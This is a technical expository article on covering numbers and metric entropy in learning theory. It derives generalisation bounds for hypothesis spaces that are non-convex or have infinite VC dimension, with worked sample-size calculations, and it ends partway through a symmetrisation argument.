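# Covering numbers in learning theory: generalisation bounds for hypothesis spaces that are not convex and not VC classes

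## What is a covering number, and what is it meant to control?

The covering number of a set at radius ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the set. It is a way to measure the size of an infinite set. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from data, the set consists of all the predictors that a learning method could return. Each predictor is a function, and a ball contains the functions within ε of a given one. When the covering number is finite, every function in the set is within ε of some function on a finite list. A guarantee that holds for every function on the list then extends, in a slightly weaker form, to every function in the set.

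The guarantee concerns the difference between a predictor's error on the data used to choose it and its error on new data. The best-known tool for bounding this difference, the VC dimension, applies to predictors that answer yes or no. Covering numbers also handle predictors that output real numbers, and the basic argument doesn't require the collection of functions to be convex or have finite VC dimension.

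### The learning problem

Supervised learning starts from a sample of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input and its output. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the example of coffee, where x lists features such as acidity, caffeine content, price and roast level, and y is a taster's score. The standard theorems assume that the pairs are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution P. Petersen and Zech concede that real data typically violate this assumption, since the coffees someone has already tasted, for example, reflect personal preference and what the local store had in stock.

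A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The squared loss is (f(x) − y)². For yes/no labels, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, L(f) averages the loss over the distribution P. It measures performance on new data, but we cannot compute it because P is unknown. The empirical risk Lₙ(f) averages the loss over the n pairs in the sample. The difference L(f) − Lₙ(f) is the generalisation gap of f.

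The learner also has to fix a hypothesis space, the set H of functions to choose from. Without one, the data barely narrow the choice, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points (Hajek and Raginsky, 2019, *ECE 543* lecture notes). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then returns a function f̂ in H with the smallest empirical risk.

Write f_H for the function in H with the smallest expected loss, and L_min for the smallest expected loss that any function at all can reach. The total error of f̂ splits in two:

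L(f̂) − L_min = [L(f̂) − L(f_H)] + [L(f_H) − L_min]

The first bracket is the sample error, or excess risk, which comes from having only n examples. The second is the approximation error, which depends on H and P and would remain with unlimited data. For the squared loss, the best possible predictor is the regression function, whose value at x is the average of y given x. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning* (Cucker and Smale, 2001) shows that L(f) equals the mean squared distance from f to the regression function, plus a noise term that no choice of f can reduce. Enlarging H typically reduces the approximation error and increases the sample error. Covering numbers are used to bound only the sample error.

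### Why one law of large numbers is not enough

For a single function, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the empirical risk is an average of n independent terms and the law of large numbers applies. Hoeffding's inequality makes it quantitative. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

Prob( |Lₙ(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, the empirical risk is off by 0.05 or more with probability at most 1.4%.

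But f̂ is not such a function, because it is chosen after seeing the sample, so its n losses are no longer independent draws. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an extreme case. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the label is −1 for inputs below 1/2 and +1 otherwise. The classifier memorises the sample, returning the stored label on each training input and +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, so ERM over the space of all functions can return it, but its expected loss is 1/2, the same as guessing.

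This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality. If we fix the memorising classifier and test it on a second sample, its average loss there will be close to 1/2, as the inequality implies. For each fixed function, samples on which the average loss is far from the expected loss are rare. But these samples differ between functions, so when H contains enough functions, almost every sample is misleading for some of them, and minimising the empirical risk tends to select those functions.

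The standard remedy is to control all the functions at once. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| ≤ ε holds simultaneously for every f in H. Since f̂ has the smallest empirical risk, it follows that

L(f̂) ≤ Lₙ(f̂) + ε ≤ Lₙ(f_H) + ε ≤ L(f_H) + 2ε

so the excess risk is at most 2ε.

If H contains only M functions, uniform convergence is easy to prove. The probability that at least one function has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities, and so at most 2M exp(−2nε²). For a fixed ε and failure probability, the number of examples needed therefore grows only logarithmically with M. The guarantee above, a gap of at most 0.05 with failure probability 1.4%, required 1,000 examples for one function; for a million functions at once it requires about 3,760. If H is infinite, this bound is infinite too, so the covering number takes the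 place of M.

### Covering, packing and metric entropy

Fix a way of measuring the distance between two functions. The covering number N(H, ε) is the least number of balls of radius ε whose union contains H. The centres need not belong to H; requiring that they do costs at most a factor of two in the radius. The packing number is the largest number of functions in H that are pairwise more than ε apart. The two are nearly interchangeable:

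N(H, ε) ≤ packing number at ε ≤ N(H, ε/2)

The left inequality holds because, when no function can be added to a packing, every function in H is within ε of some member, so the members are the centres of a cover. The right inequality holds because a ball of radius ε/2 cannot contain two functions more than ε apart, so a cover at radius ε/2 needs a separate ball for each member of the packing. Upper bounds on N usually come from building a cover and lower bounds from building a packing.

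The logarithm of the covering number is the metric entropy. (Some papers, such as *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025), use the logarithm of the packing number instead, which does not change the rates of growth discussed here.) According to *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018), Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov introduced metric entropy under the name ε-entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is a number of bits. As *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) explains, a code that stores each function of H in B bits and recovers it to within ε must have B ≥ log₂ N(H, ε), because the decoder has at most 2^B possible outputs and those outputs are the centres of a cover.

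Everything depends on the distance. Learning theory uses mainly these:

- the supremum norm, which is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x;
- the L2 distance of the distribution, which is the square root of the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over inputs drawn from P;
- the distance on the sample, which is the square root of the average of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² over the n sample inputs. A cover in this distance is an empirical cover.

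Neither of the last two can exceed the supremum norm, so a cover in the supremum norm is also a cover in both of them, and its covering numbers are the largest. The supremum norm is also the safest choice, because closeness in L2(P) carries over to the expected loss but may not carry over to the empirical loss at all. For example, the memorising classifier and the constant function +1 differ only at training inputs labelled −1. This set has probability zero, so their L2(P) distance is zero, yet their empirical risks are 0 and about 1/2. Cucker and Smale use the supremum norm for this reason ("Nothing less would do"). An empirical cover controls the loss on the sample, but extending that control to new data takes an extra step.

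Whether a covering number is finite can depend on the choice of distance. *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (2012) treats convex functions on a cube that share a bound on their values but not on their slopes. Their covering numbers are infinite in the supremum norm but finite in every Lₚ distance with 1 ≤ p < ∞. On [0, 1], for example, the functions max(0, 1 − kx) for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, … drop from 1 to 0 ever more steeply. Any two of them differ by at least 1/2 somewhere, so no finite number of small supremum-norm balls contains them all. In the L2 distance of the uniform distribution they converge to zero, so a single small ball contains all but finitely many of them.

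### Two covering numbers worked out

**A ball in d dimensions.** Let B_R be the ball of radius R in a space of dimension d, with any norm. The functions might be combinations w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d of d fixed functions, with the supremum norm at most R. For η ≤ R the claim is

ln N(B_R, η) ≤ d ln(4R/η)

Choose as many points in B_R as possible that are pairwise more than η apart, and say there are k of them. As before, balls of radius η around these points cover B_R, so N(B_R, η) ≤ k. Now shrink the balls to radius η/2. They no longer overlap, and they all lie inside the ball of radius R + η/2. In d dimensions the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d, so comparing volumes gives

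k (η/2)^d ≤ (R + η/2)^d, and hence k ≤ (1 + 2R/η)^d ≤ (4R/η)^d

Cucker and Smale prove the same bound by a slight variant of this argument. Comparing volumes also gives a lower bound. N balls of radius η can cover B_R only if N η^d ≥ R^d, so the entropy is at least d ln(R/η). For d = 10, R = 1 and η = 0.1, the covering number lies between 10¹⁰ and about 10¹⁶, and the entropy, its natural logarithm, lies between 23 and 37. The entropy is proportional to the dimension and grows only logarithmically as η shrinks.

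**Lipschitz functions.** Let H be the set of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |x − x′|. The volume argument does not apply, because no finite number of parameters describes this set. The entropy in the supremum norm is still finite, of order 1/ε.

For the upper bound, we cut [0, 1] into m equal intervals, where m is 1/ε rounded up. On each interval, we replace f by a constant, its value at the midpoint rounded to the nearest multiple of ε. Within an interval, f differs from its midpoint value by at most ε/2, and the rounding adds at most ε/2, so the step function is within ε of f. The first value of the step function has at most 1/ε + 2 possibilities. Neighbouring midpoints are at most ε apart, so f changes by at most ε between them, and each later rounded value either equals the previous one or differs from it by ε, which leaves three possibilities.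 There are therefore at most (1/ε + 2) · 3^(m−1) step functions, and the logarithm of this number is at most (ln 3)/ε + ln(1/ε + 2). If the Lipschitz condition did not restrict neighbouring values in this way, the entropy bound would be larger by a factor of order ln(1/ε). *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) uses the same kind of step functions in higher dimensions and credits Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov with the method.

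For the lower bound, we place ⌊1/(6ε)⌋ intervals of length 6ε side by side. On each interval, the function is either zero or a tent that rises with slope 1 to height 3ε and comes back down. The choices are independent, so there are 2^⌊1/(6ε)⌋ such functions. Any two differ by 3ε at the top of some tent, so no ball of radius ε contains both. The entropy is therefore at least ⌊1/(6ε)⌋ ln 2, again of order 1/ε.

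At accuracy 0.001, the upper bound is about 83 for the unit ball in ten dimensions and about 1,100 for the Lipschitz functions. The gap widens quickly as the number of input coordinates grows. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* shows that the entropy of the 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact set, in bits, is at least the covering number of the set at radius 6ε. For a cube with d coordinates, this covering number grows like (1/ε)^d, so a Lipschitz assumption alone is very weak when d is large.

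### The other measures of capacity

Covering numbers are related to several other complexity measures. *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (2026) summarises the classical theory, in which the VC dimension characterises uniform convergence for families of events (yes/no functions), while measures such as Rademacher averages and fat-shattering dimensions govern it for real-valued functions.

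The *VC dimension* of a class of yes/no functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that equal 1 on an interval [a, b] and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 2. They can give two points all four labellings, but they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. It is infinite for the family of functions that test whether sin(wx) ≥ 0, which has only one parameter, w.

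The *pseudo-dimension* extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the VC dimension of the regions under their graphs, or equivalently, the largest number of points at which thresholds can be chosen so that the functions realise every pattern of above and below. For the straight lines ax + b it is 2. With three points, a line's value at the middle one is a weighted average of its values at the outer two, so for any choice of thresholds, the lines cannot realise both "above, below, above" and "below, above, below".

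The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ adds a margin by requiring the functions to pass at least γ above or below each threshold. *Bounded variation separates weak and strong average Lipschitz* (Elperin and Kontorovich, 2025) gives its value as 1 + ⌊L/(2γ)⌋ for functions on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant L. The points must be at least 2γ/L apart, because realising both "up, down" and "down, up" at two points forces some function to change by at least 2γ between them. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, six points fit. The number grows without limit as γ shrinks. The pseudo-dimension is the supremum of the fat-shattering dimension over all scales (*Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada*, 2019), so it is infinite for this class. The fat-shattering dimension and the metric entropy of the class both grow like the inverse of the scale.

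*Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit noise. It is the average, over random signs σᵢ = ±1 for each sample input, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over f in H. A class with a single function has complexity 0. A class that contains every pattern of ±1 on the sample has complexity 1, since some function always matches the signs exactly. The class of the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity about 0.8/√n, or 0.08 for a hundred points.

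### Convex spaces and convex losses

The word "convex" has two easily confused uses here. A hypothesis space H is convex if, whenever f and g belong to H, so does every weighted average λf + (1 − λ)g with λ between 0 and 1. A loss is convex if, for each fixed true output y, its graph as a function of the prediction never rises above its chords. The squared loss is convex and the 0–1 loss is not.

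Either property can hold without the other. The Lipschitz functions above form a convex space, whatever loss one uses with them. For the reverse case, consider the functions that a single ReLU neuron can compute, max(0, wx + b), with the squared loss. Both max(0, x) and max(0, −x) are in this set, but their average is |x|/2, which slopes on both sides of zero, while every function in the set is flat on at least one side. So the loss is convex and the space is not. Larger networks do not repair this. Petersen and Zech show that for all but very strange activation functions the set of networks with a fixed architecture has "arbitrarily large holes". (That training a network is a non-convex optimisation problem is yet another matter, to do with how the loss depends on the weights.)

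The supremum-norm argument requires the loss to be bounded and to change little when the prediction changes little, but the loss need not be convex. A cover of a set also covers each of its subsets, so any collection of functions inside the d-dimensional ball of radius R has metric entropy at most d ln(4R/η), whether or not the collection is convex.

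## How does a covering number bound the error of a learned function?

The union bound controls a finite list of functions at once. For an infinite space H, we can apply it to the centres of a cover and then show that every other function in H has nearly the same generalisation gap as its nearest centre. Cucker and Smale do this for the squared loss in three theorems. Theorem A covers one fixed function, Theorem B covers all of H at once, and Theorem C covers the function f̂ that ERM returns.

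In their setting, the inputs lie in a compact set, such as a closed and bounded region of space, and H is a set of continuous functions that is compact under the supremum norm. There is also a number M such that |f(x) − y| ≤ M for every f in H and, with probability one, every pair (x, y). In the previous section M was the number of functions, but from here on it is the bound on the error. The centres of a cover belong to H, so this bound applies to them too.

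### One fixed function

Let σ² be the variance of the squared loss (f(x) − y)² of a fixed function f. Theorem A is the inequality

Prob( |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −nε² / (2(σ² + M²ε/3)) )

This is Bernstein's inequality, and its proof is short. Let Z be the squared loss minus its mean. The loss lies between 0 and b = M², so |Z| ≤ b. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality for exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)), together with the independence of the examples, gives

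Prob( average of the Zᵢ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−λnε) · (E exp(λZ))ⁿ

Now expand exp(λZ) as a power series and take expectations. The linear term vanishes because Z has mean zero. For k ≥ 2 the k-th moment of Z is at most σ²b^(k−2), and k! ≥ 2 · 3^(k−2), so the remaining terms add up to at most a geometric series, and

E exp(λZ) ≤ 1 + (λ²σ²/2) / (1 − λb/3) ≤ exp( λ²σ² / (2(1 − λb/3)) )

Setting λ = ε/(σ² + bε/3) produces the exponent in Theorem A. The same argument for −Z accounts for the factor 2.

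Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the loss, while Bernstein's also depends on its variance. With M = 1, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 examples whatever the variance. Bernstein's requires 210 when σ² = 1/4, the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, but only 32 when σ² = 0.01.

### From the centres to the whole space

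For two functions f and g in H, the difference of their squared losses at a pair (x, y) factorises:

(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² = (f(x) − g(x)) · [(f(x) − y) + (g(x) − y)]

The first factor is at most ‖f − g‖, the supremum-norm distance, and the second is at most 2M. The two losses therefore differ by at most 2M‖f − g‖ at every pair, and so do their averages over the distribution and over the sample. A function's generalisation gap is the difference between its average loss over the distribution and its average loss over the sample, so the gaps of f and g differ by at most 4M‖f − g‖.

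Cover H with balls of radius ε/(8M). Every f in H then has a centre whose gap is within ε/2 of its own. If some function in H has a gap larger than ε in absolute value, some centre must have a gap larger than ε/2. There are N(H, ε/(8M)) centres. Theorem A, with ε/2 in place of ε, bounds the failure probability of each one, and the union bound adds these probabilities up. The result is Theorem B:

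Prob( |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| > ε for some f in H ) ≤ 2 N(H, ε/(8M)) exp( −nε² / (4(2σ² + M²ε/3)) )

Here σ² is the largest variance of the squared loss over all f in H. The argument requires choosing the centres before seeing the data, since Theorem A holds only for fixed functions. The supremum norm makes this possible because, unlike the distance on the sample, it doesn't depend on the data.

### From the whole space to the learned function

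If every gap in H is at most ε/2, then the excess risk of f̂ is at most ε, by the chain of inequalities in the previous section. Putting ε/2 into Theorem B gives Theorem C:

Prob( L(f̂) − L(f_H) > ε ) ≤ 2 N(H, ε/(16M)) exp( −nε² / (8(4σ² + M²ε/3)) )

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

n ≥ [8(4σ² + M²ε/3) / ε²] · [ ln(2N(H, ε/(16M))) + ln(1/δ) ]

The proof uses three properties: H has finite covering numbers in the supremum norm, which compactness guarantees; the errors are bounded; and the squared loss is Lipschitz on that bounded range, with constant 2M. The proof does not need H to be convex, because it never averages two functions in H. It also never counts the labellings of a set of points, so it does not use the VC dimension or the pseudo-dimension.

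### How many examples the theorem requires

Suppose H is a closed set of functions inside a ten-dimensional space of continuous functions, and both the labels and the values of the functions in H lie between 0 and 1. Then M = 1, σ² is at most 1/4, and H lies in the ball of radius R = 1. H can have any shape. The volume argument of the previous section also works for a packing inside a subset of the ball, so (4R/η)¹⁰ balls of radius η with centres in H are enough to cover H.

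For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor in the sample size is 8(1 + 0.1/3)/0.01, or about 827. The cover has radius 0.1/16 = 0.00625, and its entropy is at most 10 ln 640, or about 64.6. Adding ln 2 ≈ 0.7 and ln 20 ≈ 3.0 brings the second factor to 68.3. The sample size is the product of the two factors, about 56,500 examples.

Theorem A required 210 examples for a single function at the same accuracy and confidence, so the bound for the whole space requires about 270 times as many. The cover accounts for a factor of 18.5, because it raises the logarithmic term from 3.7 to 68.3. The remaining factor of 14.6 comes from the 1/ε² term, because the proof requires accuracy ε/4 at each centre instead of ε. One halving of ε is needed to extend the bound from the centres to the rest of H, and the other to get from uniform convergence to excess risk. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra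 examples, about 3,200 to reduce δ from 5% to 0.1%.

The same calculation works for the set of single ReLU neurons max(0, wx + b) on [−1, 1], with w and b between −1/2 and 1/2. This space is not convex, for the reason given in the previous section. Changing w and b by at most η/2 each changes the function by at most η, so a grid of 160 × 160 parameter values gives a cover of radius 0.00625. The calculation also works for the set of 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], which has infinite pseudo-dimension. The step functions that cover this set lie outside H, but they also take values between 0 and 1, which is enough for the proof. In each case M = 1, σ² = 1/4 and δ = 0.05.

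| Hypothesis space | Entropy bound at radius 0.00625 | Examples for ε = 0.1 | Examples for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReLU neurons (not convex) | 10.2 | 11,400 | 49,500 |
| Closed set in ten dimensions | 64.6 | 56,500 | 244,800 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] | 180.9 | 152,600 | 1,174,500 |

Halving ε multiplies the first two figures by about 4.3. Almost all of this increase comes from the 1/ε² factor, since the entropy grows only like ln(1/ε). For the Lipschitz functions, the entropy nearly doubles and the number of examples rises by a factor of 7.7, close to the factor of 8 for growth proportional to 1/ε³.

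These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and much of the 56,500 comes from loose bounds in the proof. The proof for ERM needs an upper bound on L(f) − Lₙ(f) for every f in H, but f_H doesn't depend on the sample, so a bound for a single function is enough there. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, organises the proof this way and lets the radius of the cover vary separately from ε. With a radius of 0.001 and Hoeffding's inequality, the ten-dimensional case then needs about 6,900 examples, an eighth of the original figure.

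The bound M matters more than any of this. If H were the full unit ball, with values between −1 and 1, and the labels still lay between 0 and 1, errors could reach 2. The variance of the squared loss could then reach 4, and Theorem C would require about 971,000 examples for the same ε.

### Other losses

The squared loss enters the proof only through its range and its Lipschitz constant. Suppose a loss takes values in an interval of length b and changes by at most Λ times the change in the prediction. Then, for any radius η fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in H satisfies

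|L(f) − Lₙ(f)| ≤ 2Λη + b √( [ln N(H, η) + ln(2/δ)] / (2n) )

The first term bounds the error from replacing f by its nearest centre, and the second comes from Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the centres. Petersen and Zech prove a bound of this form with η equal to a power of 1/n. The best power depends on how fast the entropy grows as η shrinks. In a space of fixed finite dimension, η of order 1/√n is small enough, since the second term is at least of that order. For the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], whose entropy is of order 1/η, the two terms balance when η is of order n^(−1/3), and the bound on the gap is then of the same order. Chaining, which combines covers at many radii, improves on this rate.

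Sutherland works through logistic regression with labels ±1, a linear predictor f(x) = w·x, and the loss ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), whose slope never exceeds 1. If the weight vector has length at most B and the inputs length at most C, the possible losses span an interval of length BC. The excess risk of ERM on n examples in d dimensions is at most of order BC √(d ln n / n). With d = 10, BC = 1 and n = 10,000, Sutherland's bound is about 0.09 at 95% confidence.

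Whether a loss is Lipschitz can depend on what we count as the prediction. The logistic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Its slope with respect to p is 1/p in absolute value, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. But the model computes p from a score f(x), and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is at most 1 in absolute value. The cover should therefore consist of score functions, unless the model's probabilities are bounded away from zero.

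A sample size of order 1/ε² is unavoidable for Lipschitz losses in general. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) bounds the expected excess risk of ERM over ReLU networks with bounded weights by a constant times 1/√n, for any bounded Lipschitz loss. It also shows that for the absolute loss |f(x) − y|, every learning method has an excess risk of at least order 1/√n on some distribution. For the squared loss, Cucker and Smale's Theorem C* replaces 1/ε² by 1/ε when H is convex.

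The requirement of bounded errors also excludes Gaussian noise. If the labels equal a true function plus Gaussian noise, no finite M exists and Theorem C doesn't apply, however small the noise. Deng and colleagues treat this case separately for least squares. They show that the expected squared distance from f̂ to the true function is at most four times the smallest squared distance that the class can reach, plus a term that depends on the metric entropy. For a fixed network architecture, this term is of order ln n / n. Because of the factor of four, the result bounds the excess risk only when the true function lies in the class. Otherwise the bound stays above the smallest error in the class even with unlimited data.

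### Why the zero-one loss fails

When a classifier predicts the sign of f(x), the zero-one loss jumps at f(x) = 0. The loss therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the risk of a centre in the cover does not bound the risk of nearby functions. For example, the constant functions 0.001 and −0.001 are only 0.002 apart in the supremum norm, but if every label is +1, their zero-one risks are 0 and 1.

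Covering the classifiers themselves, instead of the functions f, doesn't help. Two different classifiers with values ±1 are at distance 2 in the supremum norm, however rarely they disagree. A ball of radius less than 1 can contain only one of them, so the covering number is the number of classifiers. The class of rules "answer +1 when x ≥ t", with t between 0 and 1, has VC dimension 1 but an infinite covering number.

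A common way round the problem is to replace the zero-one loss by a ramp. For labels ±1, the ramp loss equals 1 when y f(x) ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at y f(x) = γ, and remains 0 beyond that point. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, and it is never smaller than the zero-one loss. The covering bound for the ramp loss therefore also bounds the classification error, for any f in H:

classification error of f ≤ (average ramp loss of f on the sample) + (bound on the gap)

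The ramp loss penalises correct answers that come within γ of the threshold, and the radius of the cover must shrink in proportion to γ. A smaller γ therefore reduces the ramp-loss term in the bound but increases the covering-number term. The alternative is to measure distances between functions only on the sample, where a class with finite VC dimension produces a number of distinct patterns of answers that is at most polynomial in the sample size.

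Covers in the supremum norm have an advantage when test conditions differ from training conditions. In adversarial training, the loss at x is the worst loss over all inputs x′ within some distance of x. If f and g differ by at most η everywhere, their worst-case losses differ by at most Λη, so the same cover and the same proof apply. Deng and colleagues note that bounds for an empirical cover don't transfer directly to adversarial training, because two functions can agree on the sample and differ at the perturbed inputs. Functions that are close in the supremum norm also have close expected losses under every distribution of inputs, which is useful when that distribution shifts.

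### What compactness excludes

A closed set of continuous functions on a compact domain is compact in the supremum norm exactly when the functions share a bound on their values and a common limit on how fast they can vary (the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem). The set of all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 fails this condition because the functions can be arbitrarily steep, and so does any network class whose weights can grow freely.

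Petersen and Zech give an example with two neurons. The network max(0, kx + 1) − max(0, kx) is 0 for x ≤ −1/k, rises in a straight line, and is 1 for x ≥ 0. These ramps become steeper as k grows, like the convex functions in the previous section, and the covering number is infinite at small radii for the same reason. If the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the label is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the expected squared loss of the ramp is 1/(6k), which tends to zero as k grows. No network of this kind has zero loss, because all of them are continuous, so the class contains no best function f_H. Petersen and Zech prove that when networks approach an optimum outside their class in this way, their weights cannot stay bounded.

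Limiting the weights removes both difficulties. The allowed parameter values then form a closed cube, which is compact. The network function depends continuously on its parameters, and continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so the hypothesis space is compact too.

Compactness guarantees that the covering numbers are finite, which is essential, and that f_H and f̂ exist, which is only convenient. If they didn't exist, we could use functions whose risks are as close to the infimum as we like. Even finite covering numbers can be far too large to be useful. For example, the 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1]¹⁰ to [0, 1] form a compact set, but with M = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1/4, Theorem C would require at least about 10¹⁴ examples, because the entropy grows like the tenth power of 1/ε.

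### Exact minimisation and actual training

Theorem C concerns an exact minimiser of the empirical risk, which Cucker and Smale note is "not produced by an algorithm". Standard numerical methods find this minimiser for linear functions with the squared loss, but finding it for neural networks is hard in the worst case. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) show that training a ReLU network to exact global optimality is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. They add that an approximate optimum arguably often suffices in practice.

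Approximate minimisation is easy to include in the bound. Suppose training returns a function f̃ in H whose empirical risk is within τ of the minimum. The middle step of the chain then loses τ, and if all gaps are at most ε/2,

L(f̃) ≤ L(f_H) + ε + τ

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, analyses this third source of error alongside approximation error and sample error, and includes computing time in the trade-off for large problems. In practice τ is usually unknown, because measuring it would require knowing the minimum empirical risk. But if the loss is never negative, τ is at most the empirical risk of f̃, so a network that fits its training data almost perfectly also nearly minimises the empirical risk.

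Theorem B covers every function in H, so with high probability L(f̃) ≤ Lₙ(f̃) + ε for the output f̃ of any training procedure that stays inside H, even one that doesn't minimise the training loss. The right-hand side contains only the measured training loss Lₙ(f̃) and the bound ε.

H has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. If we train a network without limiting its weights and afterwards find that the largest is 3.7, we can't apply the theorem to the class with weights up to 3.7. Instead, we can apply it in advance to the classes with weights up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with failure probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8, δ/16, …, which add up to δ. After training, we use the bound for the smallest class that contains the network, here the one with weights up to 4. Its failure probability is δ/8 instead of δ, which adds only ln 8 ≈ 2.1 to the logarithmic term in the sample size.

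## Why is a finite VC dimension not needed?

When classifiers predict the sign of a real-valued function in H, their VC dimension depends only on the sign patterns that functions in H can produce. Multiplying a function by 0.001 doesn't change its signs. If H is a ball in a linear space of functions, its VC dimension is therefore the same for every radius and equals that of the whole space, which may be infinite. The covering number does depend on the radius, and can be finite even when the VC dimension is infinite.

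### Balls that realise every sign pattern

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²). It generates a space that consists of the functions f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_kK(x, x_k) and their limits. The squared norm of f is the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. Let H be the ball of functions with norm at most R.

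The kernel is strictly positive definite if this sum is positive whenever the points are distinct and the coefficients are not all zero. The Gaussian kernel has this property. For any such kernel, the k × k matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is invertible, so for any signs s₁, …, s_k and any t > 0 we can choose coefficients that give f(xᵢ) = t·sᵢ at every point. The norm of f is proportional to t, so f lies in H when t is small enough. H therefore realises every sign pattern on every finite set of distinct points, however small R is, so its VC dimension and pseudo-dimension are both infinite.

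This argument needs the kernel K to be strictly positive definite. *Strictly positive definite functions on a real inner product space* (2021) shows that if the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is zero for some distinct points x₁, …, x_k and coefficients c₁, …, c_k that are not all zero, then c₁g(x₁) + … + c_kg(x_k) = 0 for every function g in the space. For example, the kernel xx′ on the real line generates the functions g(x) = wx. They all satisfy g(2) = 2g(1), so none of them is positive at 1 and negative at 2.

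For a difficult sign pattern, t must be small. If a function in the unit ball of the Gaussian kernel takes the values t and −t at two points 0.1 apart, then t is at most about 0.07. If the points are 0.01 apart, the limit is about 0.007. Functions in the ball of radius R have values between −R and R and satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √2 R |x − x′|. On the interval [0, 1], the ball is therefore contained in a set of bounded Lipschitz functions, which we already know has finite covering numbers.

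The 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] also have infinite pseudo-dimension and behave in the same way. At each of k evenly spaced points, such a function can take either the value 1/2 + 1/(2k) or the value 1/2 − 1/(2k), regardless of its values at the other points. The class therefore realises every pattern of values above and below the threshold 1/2, but these values must get closer to 1/2 as k grows.

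Cucker and Smale derive sample sizes for balls of radius R in kernel spaces and in Sobolev spaces, which consist of functions whose derivatives up to some order have a finite mean square. These sample sizes depend on R but not on the dimension of H, and they call R "our replacement for the VC dimension (which is infinite in these examples)". For kernel spaces, the claim in brackets requires the kernel to be strictly positive definite. A polynomial kernel generates a finite-dimensional space, whose VC dimension is also finite.

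### Thresholds, and covers that depend on the sample

Conversely, a finite VC dimension does not guarantee a finite cover in the supremum norm. The threshold rules of the previous section, here with values 1 for x ≥ t and 0 for x < t, have VC dimension 1 but no finite cover at radii below 1/2. Theorem B gives no bound for this class, although the class is one of the easiest to learn.

However, the thresholds produce at most n + 1 different patterns on n sample points, so an empirical cover is small. Its centres depend on the data, which the proof of Theorem B doesn't allow, but symmetrisation solves this by adding randomness that is independent of the sample. Suppose the losses lie between −1 and 1.

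First, imagine a second sample of n independent examples, and let L′ₙ(f) be the average loss on it. Suppose some function f has |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| > ε. The second sample played no part in the choice of f, so Chebyshev's inequality applies, and for n ≥ 8/ε² we have |L(f) − L′ₙ(f)| ≤ ε/2 with probability at least 1/2. In that case the two averages differ by more than ε/2. Hence

Prob( some f has |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 Prob( some f has |Lₙ(f) − L′ₙ(f)| > ε/2 )

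The unknown expected loss no longer appears on the right.

Next, for each i, we exchange the i-th examples of the two samples if a fair coin lands heads. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the exchange multiplies the i-th term of Lₙ(f) − L′ₙ(f) by a random sign σᵢ without changing the probability on the right. If the signed difference exceeds ε/2, then the signed average over at least one of the samples must exceed ε/4, which multiplies the bound by another factor of 2.

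Finally, hold the sample fixed, so that only the signs are random. Now we may choose a cover that depends on the sample. Take one of radius ε/8, where the distance between two loss functions is the average of their absolute difference over the n examples. Replacing a function by its nearest centre changes the signed average by at most ε/8, so some centre has a signed average above ε/8. By Hoeffding's inequality, each centre does so with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/128). The union bound over the centres gives

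Prob( |L(f) − Lₙ(f)| > ε for some f in H ) ≤ 8 · E[N(ε/8)] · exp(−nε²/128)

where N(ε/8) is the covering number on the sample and E averages it over samples.

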